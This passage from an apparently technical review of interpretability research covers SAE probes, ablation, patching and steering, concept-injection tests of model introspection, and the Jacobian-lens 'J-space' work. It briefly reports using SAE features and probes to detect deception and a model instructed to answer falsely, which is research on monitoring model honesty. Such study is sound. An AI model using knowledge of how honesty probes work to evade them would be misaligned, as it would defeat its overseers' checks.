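Tyagi and Heimersheim, who used the same selection rule, point out that SAE features don't share a common scale. Suppose one feature's activation averages 50 with the property and 48 without it, with a standard deviation of 20, while another's averages 1.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule ranks the first higher because its averages differ by 2 instead of 1. But the second separates the classes far better, since its averages are two standard deviations apart, compared with a tenth of one for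 the first.

Research from 2026 has not changed the overall result much. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat older ones on one benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), SAE features from Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), notes that SAE probes combining several tokens had looked better until Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with raw-activation probes that learned how much weight to give each token. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that SAE probes and raw-activation probes both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

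An SAE calculates its features from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. They can help a probe only by making that information easier to find. These comparisons are therefore evidence against using SAEs to build classifiers, but they don't show whether the network uses the features.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To test use, researchers intervene on the network while it runs. Suppose a feature has activation *f* and direction *d*. They can change the activation vector *x* in three main ways:

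| Intervention | New vector | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| *Ablation* removes the feature | *x* − *f d* | −*f* |
| *Patching* copies its activation, *f*\*, from a run on another input | *x* + (*f*\* − *f*) *d* | *f*\* − *f* |
| *Steering* adds a chosen amount, *s* | *x* + *s d* | *s* |

The rest of the network then runs as usual. The researchers measure some output *M*, such as the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". For a small change, the effect is approximately

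change in *M* ≈ change in activation × *g*

where *g* is the output's *sensitivity*, or how much *M* changes for each unit added along *d*. To a first approximation, an active feature contributes its activation times this sensitivity. Calculating this product is a simple form of *attribution*. It is much faster than ablating thousands of features one by one, because one backward pass through the network gives the sensitivity to all of them.

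Suppose one feature has an activation of 12 and a sensitivity of 0.01, and another has an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Multiplying activation by sensitivity gives effects of 0.12 and 0.6, so the less active feature has five times the effect on the output.

Patching and steering can also give different results for the same feature. If the first feature has an activation of 12 in both inputs, patching it changes nothing, even if its sensitivity is large. Steering can have an effect even if the feature was inactive. Adding 10 units of the second feature would raise *M* by about 3, but this wouldn't show that the feature affected *M* in the original run. Researchers have also used steering to test whether a model can report a concept added to its activations.

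The approximation fails when the output does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose *M* = 3[1 − exp(−*f*/3)], which rises quickly at first and then levels off. At an activation of 12, the sensitivity is only 0.018, so the estimated contribution is 0.22, but removing the feature lowers *M* by 2.9. Attribution is therefore good for finding candidates, but researchers should check the important ones by intervening.

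### Features that affect the probe and features that affect the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that most affect a probe with those that most affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe could tell true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Its score is approximately a sum over SAE features:

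score ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ) + *b*

A feature's contribution to the probe is its activation times its alignment with the probe, and its contribution to the output is roughly its activation times the output's sensitivity to the feature. The researchers ranked features by alignment and, separately, by sensitivity. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this is more than the two to three expected by chance.

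They then ablated sets of 16 features. One set came from a method that learned which features contributed most to the probe's score, accounting for both alignment and activation.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
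| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed its score more than removing the features high in both rankings, but changed the answer only half as often. The size of the intervention can't explain this, because removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's norm and removing the shared ones only 5.7%. High sensitivity alone was no better a guide to which features would change the answer, perhaps because some of the highly sensitive features were hardly active. We would expect these results from the product rule, and testing a ranking by the product itself would have been useful.

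Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect the model, but the features most closely aligned with it don't necessarily carry that effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the features represent honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features moved the model towards answering "False" whether or not the statement was true. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

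These results come from one layer of one model. They were also less clear when Tiwari and colleagues chose features using half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features ranked highly only by alignment.

A probe's largest weights can also depend on arbitrary choices in training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe with different penalties on large weights, and its training accuracy was always at least 98%. But of the 30 features it relied on most with no penalty, only about four were still in the top 30 with the strongest penalty.

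### Features that track the input and features that change the output

The examples that most strongly activate a feature can be a poor guide to what steering with it will do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to the model's output weights. The *input score* is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, the researchers greatly amplified the feature while the model processed "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

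Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, those in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores. Features in the middle layers usually scored low on both, and few features scored high on both.

One early feature responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it didn't make the model write about anything primary, and stronger steering produced "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but with too much it wrote only "hair hair hair".

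Arad and colleagues then used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text on whether it expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. These are the average scores for steering in two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
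| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original results. Compared with its own unfiltered test, selecting features raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Because AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, filtering seems to leave out the concepts whose features score poorly, so the filtered average may cover easier cases. Even so, the result supports choosing features for steering by their effects and not only by what activates them.

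Choosing features by how closely their activation tracks a behaviour has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering on several tasks. Such a correlation can still be a useful start. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) selected parts of three models whose activation rose with how story-like a text was. They then removed each set and measured how much worse the model predicted 394 new texts.

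For SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, the damage correlated at 0.84 with how story-like the text was, compared with 0.04 for random features. For attention heads, the correlation was only 0.27, and in GPT-2 it was about zero. Liu and colleagues had measured a head's activity by the norm of its output, which doesn't show what the output contains. The sets of heads were also very small (two in GPT-2 and 28 in Llama), so other heads may have compensated for the missing ones.

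Random features are a weak control because many are inactive on any given text. Liu and Deng made a stricter comparison, using matched pairs of features. Removing a semantic feature typically changed its top token's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, while removing the matched feature changed that score by 0.02 to 0.13.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The repeated "hair" is an obvious sign of this, but the output may also look normal. Ablation carries the same risk because it sets a feature to zero, which may be an unusual value in that context. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that removing a single SAE feature could raise perplexity by 17%, though much of the damage from removing such features came from parts of other features that they had been cancelling out.

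The opposite error occurs when other parts of the network compensate. Suppose two components each supply a signal of 5, and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Removing either one leaves the output at 5, so both look useless, but removing both reduces it to zero. Normalisation can also hide an effect. If the first entry of the vector (3, 4) is set to zero, the normalised value of the second rises by 25%, because it now accounts for the vector's whole length.

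Patching part of a vector can mislead in a less obvious way. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the network ignores it. The second coordinate is always zero in practice, but the network adds it to the signal that determines the answer. That signal comes from another part of the network and is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones.

A researcher now patches the direction (0.71, 0.71), copying its value from a run on a false statement into a run on a true one. The vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the total signal falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The answer flips, as it would if the direction represented truth, but the information came only from the first coordinate and the effect on the answer came only from the second. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal this, because neither patch would change the answer.

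### A convincing combination of tests

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents whether a subject is singular or plural, and that a language model uses it to choose between "is" and "are". A probe should correctly identify the subject's number for nouns that were not in its training data, including in phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", where the last noun differs in number from the subject. It should do much worse when trained on random labels for the same words. These results would show that the vectors carry the information in a form that a simple probe can find.

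The researcher should then patch the activation along the direction between phrases such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". Patched values are better than arbitrary large ones because the model itself produced them. Patching should change "is" to "are" and "are" to "is", since a direction that merely favoured one verb would produce only one of these changes. It should have little effect on the tense or topic of what follows. Changes of the same size along other directions active at the same token should affect the verb much less.

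To guard against the illusion in the previous example, the researcher should divide the direction into the part that varies with number in ordinary sentences and the part that doesn't, and patch each separately. If the direction represents number, the first part should produce most of the effect. The final test should use sentences that played no role in choosing the direction, and preferably more than one model.

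If the probe succeeds but patching has no effect, the researcher should look for other parts of the model that carry the same information before concluding that the model doesn't use it. One way is to patch several layers or components together. If the verb changes only when they are patched together, the direction may be one of several routes by which the model uses number. If the verb still doesn't change, the researcher has evidence that the information is present but none that it helps the model choose the verb.

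## Activation strength and what a language model reports

Researchers who study human awareness ask whether a person is more likely to be able to report a representation when it is more strongly activated. Researchers can test the same question more directly in a language model, because they can set the strength of a representation and read the model's answer.

A language model's report can be evidence about its computation if the report changes when researchers change the activation it describes. A report by itself is not evidence of experience, because a model trained on people's descriptions of their thoughts and feelings could produce similar descriptions without having either.

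### Concept injection

*Concept injection* is a form of steering. Researchers add a concept's direction to the model's activations at a chosen strength, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual and, if so, what.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method on nine Claude models. To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The model then read that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and had to say whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

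Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model at a strength of 2, and a strength of 4 worked about as well. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely. Models not yet trained to be assistants often reported detecting a thought when there was none, and their correct reports never outnumbered their false alarms.

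The success rate was highest at intermediate injection strengths. When the injection was weak, the model usually said that it detected nothing. When it was too strong, the concept dominated the answer. For example, injecting "dust" made the model claim there was a faint speck of dust. Still stronger injections produced garbled text.

Sometimes an injection changed the wording of an answer without producing a report. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Similarly, the faint flashes and beeps in Noel and colleagues' experiment changed people's reaction times even when people did not report them.

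Strength also does not explain why a model reported some injected concepts but not others at the same strength. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported injections of random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on only 9 of 100 trials.

### Could the injection simply bias the answer?

On a deflationary reading, injecting a concept makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and then more likely to say the word for that concept. Together these effects could produce the answer "Yes, I detect a thought about dust" even if the model had no information about its own state. The lack of false alarms can't rule this out, because the bias would exist only during an injection.

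Lindsey tested for the first effect by injecting the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often. To test for the second, Lindsey changed the original prompt so that the model had to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This let the model mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it, but it still reported the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

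The test with unrelated questions could miss a bias toward "yes" if the model gives "yes" a much lower probability on those questions than on the question about injected thoughts. Let *L* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the logistic function converts *L* into the probability of "yes". Suppose an injection adds 3 to *L* for every question. If *L* starts at −4 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 27%. If *L* starts at −10 for a factual question, the same bias raises the probability only to 0.1%.

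Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, avoided this problem by comparing the scores themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence and asked whether it had detected a thought there. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the injection raised *L* by 3.19 for this question and by 3.22 for questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases were nearly identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

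An injection raised *L* by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, which still favours "no", so the figure of 97.3% also doesn't mean that the model usually answered yes.

This is strong evidence that a general bias explains Llama's yes-or-no answers. It is weaker evidence about Opus 4.1, because that model also had to name the concept. But Hahami and colleagues, following Morris and Plunkett (2025), point out that an injected vector can directly make the word for its concept more likely, so a correct name need not come from any monitoring of internal states. Lindsey accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence that the model represents itself as having a certain thought. Repeating the score comparison on a larger model would show how much of Lindsey's result holds up.

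### Judging strength without identifying content

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks in which a general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help. In one, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger thought. They also swapped the strengths, so that a preference for one position would cancel out. With strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate with strengths of 3 and 5. In the other task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time.

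Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in the first few layers. With injections in the second half of the model, accuracy was no better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. Relative size may also explain part of the difference. Activation vectors tend to grow as each layer adds its output, and the same injection changes the direction of a longer vector less. In the task with ten sentences, however, even injections of strength 20 failed in later layers.

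These results show that the model's answer can depend on the strength of an injection, but not necessarily that the model represents the injection as a thought. In a version with five sentences, one of them disturbed by an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention most to the disturbed sentence. The model might then give that sentence's number because its attention had shifted there. Asking an unrelated question with the same possible answers, such as which sentence is the most cheerful, would test this. If the model still tended to pick the disturbed sentence, its answer would reflect attention, not a report of an injection.

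A model may also detect an injection without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models. The models could report that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably say which concept was involved, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. Lindsey had found something similar in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When it reported an injection that hadn't happened, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". A model's correct report that a concept was injected is therefore weak evidence that it can report which concept it was.

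Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was best when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be, which fits Lindsey's finding that models without that training did poorly. So whether an activation leads to a report depends on both the activation and how developers trained the model to answer.

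### Finding what a model is ready to say

Instead of injecting a concept and waiting for a report, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for the representations that a model is generally in a position to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For 1,000 texts, they calculated how a small change to the activation vector *h*ₗ at layer *l* would change the final-layer vector *h* at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results:

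*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The more an activation vector points along the direction for "lightning", the more it tends to make the model output "lightning", now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*, because a matrix of sensitivities is called a Jacobian.

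Averaging across texts matters because an activation can promote a word for reasons specific to one text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "lightning" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 1 in three others, while a second direction raises it by 1 in all four. The first has an average effect of 0 and the second has an average effect of 1, so only the second makes the word generally available.

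Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The units that carry the J-space also carry everything else the model represents. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, after subtracting what an equal number of random directions would explain.

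### Position in activation space or strength

To test whether the J-space has a special role in reports, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They rescaled both parts to the same length before using them.

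In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another, for example soccer with rugby.

| What they swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

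The injection task gave a similar result. Injecting the J-space part led to correct reports nearly as often as injecting the Jacobian-lens directions, but injecting the remainder seldom did, even at several times the strength. The researchers then changed the remainder while holding the concept's J-space activations at their normal values. The remainder's effect disappeared in the swapping task and almost disappeared in the injection task, so even its small influence had passed through the J-space.

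Position in activation space predicted the model's reports much better than size did, so the largest part of a concept's representation was not the part that determined the report. Strength still mattered within the J-space, where the model tended to be more likely to give answers with higher Jacobian-lens scores. In a test of facts about countries, animals, months and numbers, swapping one item's direction for another's changed the answer as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101.

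Position and strength are also harder to separate than the experiment suggests. In the middle layers, the next layer amplified Jacobian-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Two changes that start at the same size can therefore differ greatly in size a few layers later, so position may predict reports partly because it determines how strong a signal becomes. Another test could match the two parts by their size in later layers.

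To be reported, a signal also has to reach the place where the model composes its answer. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of attention heads that best passed J-space content from one token to another. Reports of injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, while the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Like deCharms and Zador's neuron without an axon, a representation can be active but unable to influence the report.

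### Reports, reasoning and automatic behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues chose their directions by their effect on words, so we would expect those directions to influence what the model says. More surprisingly, they also influence reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 similar questions.

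The researchers checked this with vectors they had found for the unspoken step without using the Jacobian lens. Swapping the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, but on only 6% when they held the J-space activations fixed.

Other information guided the model's behaviour without passing through the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines of text at the right width without a character count appearing in its J-space. When the researchers asked for the count, it did appear there, and changing it changed the answer. A model may therefore represent and use information that it can't report.

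The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would show "prompt injection" as two separate words. The researchers can't make sense of some of its results and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

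### Objections to the workspace comparison

The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that content becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark but doubt several parts of the comparison. They mainly object that the paper's first draft did not show that content enters the J-space in an all-or-none way.

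Gurnee and colleagues gave a language model a blend of two words, such as the names of two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation vector shifted with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

This is only partial evidence of all-or-none entry. The switch also occurred in the activation vector as a whole, though somewhat later than in the J-space. The blend always contained a country, so the experiment tested how the model selects between two contents, not whether a single content enters suddenly as it gets stronger. Varying the contrast of an image, as Dehaene and Naccache propose, would test for sudden entry.

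Dehaene and Naccache also point out that 25 active directions is far more than the three or four items people can usually keep in mind. But several directions may belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of them at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Holding a concept in mind also made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic, as expected if the workspace is limited. Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

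Loops between brain areas can keep a content active, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The model can build a loop only by writing tokens and reading them back. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can do some of what a loop does. How much this difference matters depends on whether the theory requires loops or only their effects.

Even a perfect match would leave the question of experience open for anyone who thinks experience involves more than making information available. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to disappear once science explains how the brain processes conscious information. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

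One of the paper's experiments gives a reason to be cautious about what models say on the subject. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in more mechanical language. Its language also became more mechanical when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, whether or not the model has any experience of its own.
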